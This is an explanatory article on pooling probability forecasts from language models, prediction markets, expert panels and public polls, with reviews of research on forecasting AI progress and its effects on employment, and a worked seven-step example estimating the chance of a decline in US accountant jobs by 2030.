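The method has four steps, and each uses only questions that had resolved before the forecast in hand:

1. Find the weights, adding up to 1, that would have given the lowest squared error on all past questions. A small penalty discourages large weights. These are the common weights.
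2. Do the same with only the questions from one source, such as the market Polymarket.
3. Mix the two sets of weights according to how many questions from that source, *n*, have resolved:

$$w=\frac{n}{n+50}\,w_{\text{source}}+\frac{50}{n+50}\,w_{\text{common}}$$

4. Recalibrate the pooled forecast, using the outcomes of earlier pooled forecasts.

The third step is shrinkage. Suppose the common weights give the language models 20% in total, but the questions from one source alone suggest 5%:

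| Resolved questions from that source | Weight on the language models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 17.5% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 8% |
| 1,900 | 5.4% |

Ten questions could easily suggest 5% by luck, so they barely change the weight. Nineteen hundred questions almost settle it.

Until 150 questions have resolved across all sources, the method treats the history as too short and returns the existing forecast unchanged. After that, a source with no history of its own gets the common weights.

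Using the same weights for every source would have improved the existing forecasts by 1.9%, a bit more than half the gain achieved with separate weights. More complex methods, including one built from hundreds of small decision trees, improved them by up to 3.57%, but Tiwari and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these methods and the simpler pool.

The gain depended heavily on where the existing forecast came from:

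| Existing forecast | Questions | Its Brier score | Pool's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold (market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Statistical methods on US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
| Statistical methods on Yahoo Finance data | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.1% |

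The fourth row is closest to a question about the number of accountants because it starts from a statistical forecast of an official figure. In that case, the language models added information missing from the past data.

The models also got less weight when more people had taken part in a market or crowd. Their average weight was 20% in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 3% in the quarter with the most. Larger crowds may already know most of what a language model could add. This doesn't show that a poll with thousands of votes needs little help from a model, because the people in these markets and crowds were making forecasts that would later be checked against what happened.

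The overall result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the language models made their forecasts after the events, so some outcomes may have leaked into the training data, even though Tiwari and colleagues allowed at least 31 days between each model's training cutoff and the forecast date. Second, the improvement was about the same size on 1,173 later questions, at 0.0023, but its confidence interval included zero.

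### Asking a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a rule that needs no weights. A person and a machine separately answer yes or no. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *m* the chance that the machine is. If everyone's errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer with probability

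$$hm+h^2(1-m)+(1-h)\,m\,h$$

In the first term, the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the machine and the second person are right.

If people are right 65% of the time and the machine 75%, the rule would be right 76.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a majority vote of three people. The rule would need an average of 1.4 people per question, while the majority vote would need 2.5, even if the third person voted only to break a tie.

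Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six sets of past decisions, two of which consisted of forecasts. One had 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with answers from 111 people who had not seen any machine forecasts. The other had 422 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, with answers from 500 people and from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted people's forecasts above 50% as "yes" and those below as "no". For the machine forecasts, they used the cut-off that worked best for the rule. They got similar results when they chose the cut-off on one part of the data and tested it on the rest.

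The rule was right more often than a three-person majority, by 10.4 percentage points on the competition's questions and 4.5 points on ForecastBench's. It also used 28% fewer human answers on the competition's questions. But the machine alone was more accurate than the rule on both sets of questions and on the four other datasets.

This happens partly because the formula assumes independent errors. People's answers were more closely correlated with one another than with the machine's, especially in the competition data, so a second person often repeats the first person's mistake, and together they overrule a machine that was right.

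The rule is most useful where a person has to approve every decision, as in medicine. It suits a forecast of accounting jobs less well because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. However, a site could borrow the idea of consulting scarce experts only where its sources disagree. In June 2026 the model's 39% and the poll's 66% for accountants were on opposite sides of 50%, so a practising accountant's forecast would be a good addition to that page. The clerks' figures of 100% and 82% were both above 50%.

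### Adding AI forecasts to market prices

A prediction market's price already combines many people's opinions, so it is hard to improve on. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tried to do so with an AI system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. They tested it on 1,610 forecasts, five for each of 322 markets. The AI system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A pool of the two with learned weights, about one-third on the AI and two-thirds on the market, scored 0.106 on data not used to set the weights.

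The confidence interval for the AI's weight was 12% to 47%, so equal weights would probably have given the AI too much influence. On a smaller set of 76 questions, the interval was 42% to 100%. A few dozen outcomes are enough to tell roughly which source deserves more weight, but not how much more.

A language model's accuracy also depends on the evidence it gets, so a weight learned with one news source may not suit another. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for questions open on prediction markets in September 2026, and later had language models forecast from those records. On the 144 questions they scored, every model was less accurate than the market price. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

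One source can be so much more accurate than the other that an equal-weight average does worse than the better source alone. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on Manifold for 208 questions. Each model's Brier score was 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's on the date the model's training data ended. The average of the models scored 0.266, about twice the market's score. For a simple average of the two to beat the market alone, the models' average would have had to differ from the market price by about 52 percentage points on a typical question.

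Results from narrower tests are mixed. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that combining a language model's forecast with the market price improved predictions of which words company executives would use on earnings calls. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models predicted how new ventures would do. The best model's predictions matched the outcomes better than any combination, including its pairing with the best human. But the researchers identified the best model after the results were in. Someone choosing beforehand might have picked a worse one, and combining forecasts protects against that mistake.

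How much a weaker source adds depends on how its errors relate to those of the other sources, as it does with individual forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, makes the same point about AI models. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of human–machine systems, lists how to handle correlation among the field's open problems.

### Keeping the sources apart

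The simplest way to limit correlated errors is to stop one source from seeing the other's answer. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by giving their language models the existing forecast and asking the same 4,974 questions again:

| | Models did not see the forecast | Models saw the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
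| Average gap from the existing forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Best possible gain from pooling | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

Showing the models the forecast they were supposed to improve made their own forecasts more accurate, but it also moved them closer to that forecast and reduced their value to the pool by 53%.

A similar effect may explain an odd result from Alur and colleagues. On the 76 questions, adding the market price to their system's forecast did not help: the system scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 when pooled with the price. But the system also scored 0.075 on these questions when the researchers gave it the market price, compared with 0.085 without it. The price had probably already influenced the forecast, so there was little to gain from adding it again.

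On the website, this kind of influence would change the weights without anyone noticing. Suppose visitors would have said 66%, but they see the model's 39% and move halfway towards it, to 52.5%. The site's equal-weight average would then be 45.75%, which in effect gives the model 75% of the weight.

In SAGE, people who saw a machine forecast made better pooled forecasts, which seems to point the other way. But SAGE paid its users, scored them and offered prizes for accuracy, and some had about half an hour of training that covered when to trust a model. Even then, only the skilled users clearly benefited. People who click once on a website are more likely to copy the machine forecast or react against it.

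A site can get the benefits of both approaches by asking people for their forecasts twice. Berger and colleagues describe experiments in which people answer alone, then see the machine's answer and may revise their own. A site that saved both answers could pool the first with the model's forecast and later check whether the revisions had improved accuracy.

### What a poll without scores can borrow

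The website Will Robots Take My Job? could start collecting model and lay forecasts separately now, without waiting to see what happens to jobs, by hiding its calculated risk until a visitor has voted. The operator would also have to keep a version of the model that it has not adjusted in response to surprising poll results. Old votes would remain a problem because nobody recorded what those visitors had seen before they voted.

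The finding that a weaker source can help is less useful to the site. The poll should perhaps get some weight even if it is much less accurate than the model, but only if its disagreements with the model tend to correct the model's errors. About 21% of the weights that Tiwari and colleagues fitted were negative, because the combined forecast did better by moving away from those forecasts. Without outcome data, the site can't tell whether its poll should get a weight of 30%, zero or less than zero.

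Learned weights don't transfer to a poll that nobody scores. Shrinkage does not solve this, because the common weight also needs a source, and weights learned from language models and prediction markets are little help in deciding how to weight anonymous clicks. Under Tiwari and colleagues' rule for short histories, the site would publish its existing forecast unchanged. But that rule assumes the existing forecast has earned some trust, and neither the calculated risk nor the poll has.

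The site covers hundreds of occupations, so it could pass 150 outcomes quickly if it began asking questions that resolve. But one recession could decide most of those outcomes, whereas Tiwari and colleagues' 4,974 questions came from 4,119 separate events or data series. The site should therefore let its weights move away from the default more slowly than *n*/(*n* + 50) implies, and wait for outcomes from several years before trusting the weights.

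## Who has a track record on AI and jobs

Forecasts about jobs resolve slowly, so a site that pools them may want to weight forecasters by their track records on other subjects. The simplest way would be to give extra weight to superforecasters, who earned their track records on geopolitics, when they forecast accounting jobs, for example. This makes sense only if their skill carries over to forecasting AI, and if skill at forecasting AI carries over to forecasting employment. Researchers can now test the first condition because many questions about AI progress have resolved, but they have very little evidence on the second.

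### How each group did on AI progress

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Four of them show how much AI progress surprised both groups. Three were about scores on language model tests, and one was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

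| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Bayes' rule can turn these results into weights. Someone who starts by trusting both groups equally would, for each question, multiply the odds in favour of the experts by the probability the experts gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the other group gave it. If the four questions were independent, the odds would reach 65 to 1. But all four outcomes probably depended on one surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Counting the four as a single piece of evidence of average strength gives odds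 of about 2.8 to 1, or 74% of the weight for the experts.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on green technology, unlike on AI, though both groups expected it to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters tended to expect less change than experts, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. Employment has usually changed slowly, like the price of hydrogen, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

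Two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, were more accurate than the individual forecasters. The median of the forecasts did better than the typical forecaster by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The tournament's results are also a reason for caution about lay polls. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. If taking a median helped the public as much as it helped the participants, the public's median forecast would still be about 0.8 standard deviations worse than a typical participant's.

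More recent forecasts of AI were also too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the same institute, surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 33% of the problems on a hard coding test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so the score is rough, but the model still reached it about five years earlier than predicted.

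Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd is a LEAP panellist who was judging his own forecasts as well as other people's, and he scored them less formally than the tournament did. But like the tournament, he found that experts did better than superforecasters.

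Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with results on several tests. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Respondents may have done well partly because they were forecasting only a year ahead.

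Superforecasters have also had the best forecast on at least one AI question. LEAP's groups forecast when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, and the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled people (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Superforecasters may have come closest because they know a lot about forecasting.

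A record of forecasting geopolitics should therefore get some weight on AI questions, but less than a record of forecasting AI itself. On the evidence so far, a site should not give superforecasters more weight than AI experts on how fast AI will improve.

### Forecasting AI and forecasting jobs

Todd notes that most of the forecasters who underestimated AI correctly expected no large effects on jobs or economic output by now. That is only weak evidence of skill, because anyone who always predicted no change would also have been right.

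*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models drafted and researchers at RAND checked, describes a large survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. AI researchers' forecasts should get little weight on long-run questions about work, because that date moved by 48 years in one year.

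The people with the best record on AI progress also make some of the most extreme forecasts about jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist in the largest study of such forecasts expects unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI advances very fast. Knowing their products well does not make company leaders experts on how quickly other firms will use those products.

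### The largest survey of economic forecasts

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, far more effort than a vote on a website, but only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it, so this panel was self-selected too. To correct for some of this, they weighted the economists to match the experience and location of all the economists they had invited. They paid participants for their time and gave prizes for well-argued reasons, not for accuracy.

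Participants first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals and clerks.

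On average, economists gave these 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%.

Participants then forecast the economy, both overall and under each scenario. The main measure of work was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. These are the median forecasts:

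| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050 | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Some of the decline comes from an ageing population rather than AI. Even with slow AI progress, the economists expected a fall to 59.2% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute the gap between that and 55.0% mainly to AI. The gap is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

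If forecasters usually underestimate AI progress, an analyst can correct for this by raising the probability of the rapid scenario without changing their estimates of its economic effects. Treating the economists' medians as averages, their overall forecast of 61.0% for 2030 implies about 61.3% if AI progress is not rapid. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% would then lower the overall forecast by 0.8 points, or roughly 2 million people, to 60.2%. Even this large correction changes the 2030 employment forecast only a little, because these economists expect firms to take years to adopt new technology.

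Karger and colleagues also asked each participant to rank 10 of 43 broad occupational groups by expected change in employment from 2025 to 2030, and to mark which would grow and which would shrink. Economists were most optimistic about personal care, personal services, health and the armed forces, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. They were slightly more pessimistic about most groups when they assumed rapid AI progress, but the differences were not statistically significant.

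The classification puts accountants among business and administration professionals, and bookkeeping clerks among numerical and material recording clerks. On average, only about 16 economists would have seen each group. If half of them predicted growth, the margin of error would be around 25 percentage points either way, so we can't conclude much about accountants from the ranking.

The economists' expectations showed no relationship with the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, so someone pooling exposure scores with human forecasts would often find that the two disagree. This result doesn't show which would be right.

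### Differences between groups and within them

The four groups' median forecasts for 2030 lie within one percentage point of each other. Whatever weights a site gave the groups, a weighted average of their medians would fall between 61% and 62%. The economists disagreed more among themselves. To show how much, Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's forecasts and split the total variance into parts. Leaving out the scenarios, the split is

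$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid i)\right]+\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y\mid i]\right)$$

where *Y* is the participation rate and *i* is the forecaster. The first term is how unsure the average forecaster is, and the second is how much the forecasters' central estimates differ. Adding the scenarios divides that disagreement into disagreement about how fast AI will improve and disagreement about what would happen to work at a given speed.

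| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts of participation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 88% | 60% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 12% | 40% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The economists' central estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points for 2030 and 4.3 for 2050, while the groups' medians for 2050 were only 1.8 points apart. A site would therefore gain more from identifying accurate individuals than from choosing weights for economists, superforecasters and the public. Group weights matter more for extreme cases. For example, under rapid progress, AI experts expected 8% unemployment in 2050 and economists expected 6%.

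The last row of the table is another reason not to rely on AI track records, because knowing who is right about the speed of AI would remove very little of the disagreement about jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI, not economics. Karger and colleagues concede that their figures may understate his case, since two people can picture different machines under the same label, "rapid". They also left out 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because the forecasts contradicted one another.

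Similar medians do not prove that the groups are equally accurate. All four could be wrong in the same direction, as experts and superforecasters were about AI in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the study, says that researchers will be able to compare the groups' accuracy as outcomes become known.

### Official projections and language models

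The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published occupational projections for decades, so it has a longer record on jobs than any of these panels. In its 2022 review of supposedly threatened occupations, its projections were close for the group as a whole but missed the steepest declines.

Forecasts that mostly continue a trend would produce that mixture. Since the trend rule was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, an official projection belongs in the pool as a third source beside the model and the crowd. It should get less weight in estimating the probability of a steep fall, because the projections have failed there.

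The Congressional Budget Office expects a labor force participation rate of about 62.1% in the late 2040s, while the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects 58.3% in 2050. At today's population, the difference is around 10 million people.

Language models could be a fourth source. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) had three models extend past data on job advertisements in 55 US sectors into 2024 and 2025. They compared the forecasts with a moving average of the last three values. The table shows typical errors, in points on an index of job postings, calculated from the mean squared errors.

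| Forecast | Moving average | Best language model set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 39.0 | 25.6 |
| Quarterly | 22.9 | 34.7 |

The best model, GPT-4o-mini, did better than the simple rule on yearly data but worse on quarterly data. The smallest model sometimes gave absurdly large numbers when the researchers asked it for growth rates. Job advertisements measure hiring plans, not employment.

All three models date from 2024, and AI forecasting has improved a lot since. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 systems trailed by 12.08 points, so choosing the best few mattered more here than having a large crowd. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats top human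 forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how far this extends to unusual ones. Employment in 2035 is an unusual question because few similar ones have resolved.

### Setting weights before outcomes arrive

Nobody can score forecasts for 2035 yet, but there are four ways to estimate who deserves more weight in the meantime.

The site asks each forecaster about related events that resolve within a year or two. It scores the answers, shrinks the scores toward the average, and uses them to weight each forecaster's answer to the long-run question. LEAP has asked a suitable short-term question, about what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies in 2026 will have a year's experience or less. The share was 7% when the panel answered, down from 15% in 2023.

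The effect on the pooled forecast depends on whether accurate people have different long-run views:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}-\bar p=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,p)}{\bar w}$$

The gap between the weighted and simple averages depends on the covariance between people's weights and their forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on risks up to 2100, so weighting by accuracy would have barely changed the average. Whether the more accurate people will also do better in the long run remains unknown until more of the tournament's questions resolve. Short-run questions about employment have another problem. The official count of accountants, for example, averages three years of surveys and hardly changes in one, so a forecaster could do well just by knowing that.

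**Test questions with known answers.** Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician, developed this method for panels of experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for perhaps ten quantities that the organiser knows and the expert does not. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organiser compares these expected shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*, over *N* questions, and calculates

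$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3>2N\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}\right)$$

*C* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The expert's weight is *C* multiplied by a score for giving narrow ranges, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off such as 0.05.

With ten questions, and errors split evenly between too high and too low, the scores are:

| True values outside the expert's 90% range | *C* |
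|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

Two questions can therefore change someone's weight eightfold, which is a lot to base on a short test. The test questions also have to resemble the one being forecast. Asking how many tax preparers worked in the US in 2024 tests knowledge of past employment, not judgement about AI. People can look up the answer, and a language model may have seen it in training. Questions based on employers' unpublished payroll data would be better.

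**Scoring people against their peers.** Instead of waiting for the outcome, the site pools everyone else's forecasts and measures how far each person is from the result. Suppose the true chance is *q* and the crowd's forecast is *q* + *b* plus random error with variance *v*, where *b* is the crowd's bias. For someone who says *p*, the expected squared distance is

$$(p-q-b)^2+v$$

Peer scoring ranks people exactly as their expected Brier scores would if the crowd is unbiased, but when the crowd is biased, it rewards people who share the crowd's mistake. If the true chance is 30% and the crowd says 50%, someone who says 45% scores much better than someone who says 30%. In 2022, peer scoring would have penalised anyone who gave AI a good chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

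Another version asks people to predict what a panel will say. The answers are easy to misread, because expecting 30% of a panel to choose the rapid scenario is different from giving that scenario a 30% chance. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its first LEAP report and the post announcing it after a critic found an error in the institute's treatment of such a question.

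Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people for their own answer and the share of others they expect to agree with it, then picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 70% of visitors say that the number of accountants will fall by at least a tenth by 2030. Those who say yes expect 85% of people to say yes, and those who say no expect 80% to say yes. On average, visitors predict that 83.5% will say yes, but only 70% do, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

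People who know something unusual often also know what most others believe. An accountant who has seen firms struggle to hire may expect the public to be pessimistic, while the public doesn't know that accountants disagree. A site could therefore give more weight to people who predict others' answers well.

The method works best when some people already know the answer, as with a trivia question. Nobody knows how many accountants there will be in 2030, and most of the variance in the economists' forecasts came from their own uncertainty. The method would also favour a mistaken view that was popular among insiders, for example if accountants were too confident about their profession and knew that outsiders disagreed.

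## A pooling procedure worked through for one occupation

A site could turn the accountant page's 39% and 66% into one defensible forecast in seven steps. The job counts, the record of past projections and the panel's forecast used below are real. The formula for converting the score, the visitors' answers to a new question and the weights are made up for illustration, because nobody has collected the data needed for them.

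### Step 1: Fix the event and the date

The event to forecast is that the OEWS estimate of employed accountants and auditors for May 2030 is at least 10% below the estimate for May 2025. Office Blues' *Accountants and Auditors Salary*, which reprints the official data, gives 1,449,500 for May 2025, so the event happens if the 2030 estimate is 1,304,550 or lower.

The question has to specify its data source because counts of accountants differ. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors* shows the workforce falling 11%, from 1,927,085 in 2014 to 1,714,965 in 2024, while the OEWS count rose over the same decade.

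The question also has to include the occupation code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects a 6% fall in jobs for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks between 2025 and 2035, while its 2024–34 projection for accountants was 5% growth. A voter who confuses the two could give a sensible answer about the wrong occupation.

The threshold should be well above the noise in the survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a standard error of 0.4% for the accountant estimate, or about 5,700 jobs. The count rose by 1,210 between 2024 and 2025, which could easily be sampling error. A 10% fall would be about 145,000 jobs.

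### Step 2: Find the base rate and the official projection

At a steady pace, a 10% fall in five years becomes a 19% fall in ten, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the 2022 BLS review, 128 of 669 occupations (19%) shrank by an average of at least 20% per decade between 1999 and 2018. Large occupations shrank that fast less often. Of the jobs in occupations with more than 250,000 workers, only 9% were in ones that did.

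Counting occupations that fell 10% per decade instead would give 28%, which is too high because that pace is only half as fast. But averages over 19 years hide steep five-year declines, so 9% and 19% may both be a little low. For example, one professional forecaster on Metaculus points out that the number of photographic process workers halved between 2010 and 2015.

*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* gives 1,051,220 accountants. That number grew by 38% over the next 20 years, but by only 1% between 2023 and 2025.

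BLS projects that jobs for accountants and auditors will grow 4.6%, from 1,579,800 in 2024, including the self-employed, to 1,652,600 in 2034 (*Accountants and Auditors* page of its career handbook). It expects AI to automate routine work such as data entry, but not to reduce overall demand for accountants.

We can use past forecast errors to convert the projection of 4.6% growth into a probability. Accountants would have to fall about 24 percentage points short of their ten-year projection to shrink at the pace of the event. The BLS review compares projected and actual growth from 2008 to 2018 for 26 supposedly threatened occupations. Four fell that far short: surgeons, computer programmers, telemarketers, and reservation and ticket agents. That gives a probability of about 15%.

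That may be high for a typical occupation, but writers often cite accountants as threatened too, and 15% lies between the 9% and 19% from the longer record. Earlier examples assumed a base rate of 15%, and this one uses the same figure, now with some evidence behind it.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) describes its projections as a scenario in which technology progresses at its historical rate, not a forecast. It warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. Any evidence that AI will differ from past technology has to come from the other sources.

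### Step 3: Recalibrate the score

The made-up formula from the section on matching the two questions converts a score of 39% into a 17% chance of the event.

Recalibration also makes the forecast less sensitive to changes in the site's model. The same formula converts the older score of 69% into 21%. Replacing the old model with the new one lowered the site's equal-weight average by 15 points, but would lower the final forecast here by less than two points.

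### Step 4: Replace the click poll with a dated question

The site asks visitors for a percentage chance of the event in step 1 before showing them the score. Nobody has asked this question, so suppose the median answer is 40%.

The visitors have no track record, and the site should move their answer most of the way towards the base rate. One way is to keep only a quarter of the distance in log-odds. The log-odds of 40% are −0.41 and those of the 15% base rate are −1.73, so the recalibrated value is

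$$-1.73+\tfrac14\,(-0.41+1.73)=-1.40$$

which is a probability of 20%. This is the formula for extremizing away from the base rate, but with a factor below 1, so it has the opposite effect. The quarter is a guess that the site would replace once some answers had resolved. If visitors said 66% again, the recalibrated figure would be 24%.

### Step 5: Add a panel with a track record

On 5 December 2026, 36 people on Metaculus had forecast the change in US employment of financial specialists by 2030. Five of them were professionals, each with at least 75 scored questions. Fitting a normal curve to the combined forecast's 25th percentile (a fall of 14.3%) and median (a fall of 3.3%) gives a 34% chance of a fall of at least 10%.

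This number depends a lot on the event chosen. The chance of a fall of at least 5% by 2030 would be about 46%, and the chance of a fall of at least 10% by 2035 is just under 50%.

Financial specialists are only a stand-in for accountants. According to a note on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as financial specialists*, the occupations in the group vary meaningfully. One professional quoted in Metaculus' *Financial Specialists* expects the worst losses in entry-level and routine roles, of which accounting has many. Another thinks auditors' legal liability for their opinions will slow their replacement. The official 2024–34 projection was 5% for both accountants and financial specialists, so there is no strong reason to adjust the 34% in either direction.

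### Step 6: Pool in log-odds

The panel gets a weight of 0.6 because some of its members have records, although on other subjects. The score gets 0.3 and the poll 0.1. The base rate and official projection get no weight of their own, because the recalibration of the poll already uses them and a properly fitted formula would build in the base rate too. The pooled log-odds are

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.17}{0.83}+0.1\ln\frac{0.20}{0.80}+0.6\ln\frac{0.34}{0.66}=-1.01$$

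which gives a probability of 27%. There is no extremizing, since the panel, the visitors and the site's operator probably rely on much of the same news.

The pooled 27% is about half the naive average of 52.5%. Making the changes one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Forecast | Result | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 39% and 66% | 52.5% | |
| Plain average after converting both to the dated event (17% and 20%) | 18.5% | −34.0 |
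| Add the panel, with equal weights | 23.7% | +5.2 |
| Use weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 | 27.5% | +3.8 |
| Pool log-odds instead of probabilities | 26.7% | −0.8 |

Changing the question affects the forecast far more than any other step, and the choice of pooling rule has little effect. The size of the first effect depends on invented numbers, but the final forecast is less sensitive to them. For example, if the score had become 25% and the poll 35%, the pooled forecast would be 31%.

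Other weights move the result by several points:

| Weight on score, poll and panel | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 27% |
| Equal | 23% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 30% |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 (no panel) | 18% |
| 0, 0, 1 (panel only) | 34% |

With any set of positive weights, the pooled forecast would stay between 17% and 34%, the lowest and highest inputs. The panel's figure is partly a guess, because its published percentiles show only that the chance is between 25% and 50%. Using 25% or 50% as the panel's figure, with the original weights, would give a pooled forecast of 22% or 35%, respectively.

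### Step 7: Publish the forecast with its range

A single number is easy to remember, but it hides how far apart the sources are. If both numbers are shown, readers must decide what to do with the gap, and the current *Accountants and Auditors* page on Will Robots Take My Job gives them little help. It describes the poll result as a "66% chance of full automation" and says employees may find reassurance in the calculated "39% chance of automation". However, the poll question was not about full automation, and the site's operator does not offer the calculated score as an exact forecast.

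The page also mislabels the projected 4.6% growth in accountant jobs by 2034 as a rise in "job openings." BLS expects about 124,200 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. A student could reasonably care more about openings than growth.

A better display would put the pooled forecast first and the disagreement directly below it:

| Item | What visitors would see |
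|---|---|
| Forecast | About a 27% chance that the US will have at least 10% fewer employed accountants and auditors in May 2030 than in May 2025 |
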